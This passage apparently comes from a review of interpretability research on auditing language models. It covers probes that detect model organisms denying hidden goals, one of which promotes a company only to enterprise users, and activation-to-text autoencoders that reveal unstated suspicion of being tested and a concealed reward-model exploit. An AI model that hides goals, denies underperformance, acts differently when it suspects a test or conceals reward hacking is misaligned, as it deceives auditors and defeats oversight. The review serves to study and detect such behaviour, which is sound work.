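The mathematics organism is still hard to interpret. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn of the conversation showed the organism answering a mathematics question wrongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal. Another explanation is that the example turned an introspective falsehood into a contextual one, because the model's denial of underperforming now followed a deliberately wrong answer. FIBS trains probes to detect this kind of contradiction.

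### A goal tied to one persona

The Bird Labs organism promotes the company only if the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. If the prompt marks the user as a free customer, the organism behaves like the original model. On held-out questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise users and in none of 159 answers to free users.

The probe's performance also depended on the type of user. It caught 94 per cent of the organism's denials of its goal to enterprise users, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users at the same false-positive rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 for enterprise users to 0.745 for free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that speaks to free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

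If so, the probe was right about the persona that was speaking, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would have missed the goal. The work on the Assistant Axis showed that models can take on many characters, so auditors would have to find the one with the goal before a probe could detect it. The researchers consider this the main obstacle to using probes for ambitious audits before release.

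### Why the results differ from the earlier failure

On the seven shared organisms, the Did-You-Lie probe of Cooney and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues had 0.94. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their comparison to resemble the earlier test and used honest answers to control questions as the negative cases. The improvement came from the organisms about gender and those with the four other behaviours. On the mathematics organism, the axial probe did slightly worse, with 0.70 against about 0.74.

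To see how much the probe's design mattered, the researchers also trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS. These had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. With the best layer, switching to the axial probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The rest must come from other differences, including the training data, the questions and the position of the hidden states. With the worst layer, the probe's design accounts for the whole gap, so the benefit of FIBS itself is uncertain.

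The 0.94 is also less impressive because the organism's reasoning was still in the transcript when the probe scored its denial, and the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. The probe could therefore have relied on a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. In the main test, which left out the reasoning and used different honest answers, the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90.

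The two studies also emphasise different measures. The earlier probes failed most strikingly on balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while the new results are mainly AUROCs. The larger probes rank lies above honest denials much more reliably than the earlier ones did, but these results only partly show whether a threshold chosen in advance would work on a new organism.

### Turning hidden states into text

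A probe can answer only the question it was built for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two language models, both copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training minimises the average of

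‖h − reconstructed h‖²

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. This objective does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and added a KL penalty. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning. The reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the hidden states.

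Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

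They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unstated suspicions that it was being tested. Such suspicions matter because safety results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it expected a test. For each transcript, the researchers produced descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses and counted the transcript as positive if any description referred to an evaluation.

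On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were positive by this measure. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions (4 per cent) were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview also seemed to suspect more often than it said that it was being tested.

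Reaching the 5 per cent cut-off is weak evidence of suspicion in any single evaluation. If the method wrongly found suspicion at one token in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be positive, because it checks 50 tokens in each. A control group of 50 transcripts is also too small to establish the background rate, which could plausibly be above 10 per cent. The method can also miss suspicion. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the randomly chosen tokens missed the relevant passage.

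Better evidence comes from experiments that should make the model more or less suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model's hidden states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell to match on all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The method therefore seems to track relative levels of suspicion, but a result of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thought it was being tested 20 per cent of the time.

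In another experiment, the researchers edited the descriptions. They told the model in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the original state. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one. This shows that the descriptions can capture information that affects the model's behaviour, at least in a simple case.

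In the last test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this. The agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the new method could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The verbaliser in this audit was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the objective as well as on the hidden state it received. Success also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias directly. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviours, but not the common cause that the auditor was looking for.
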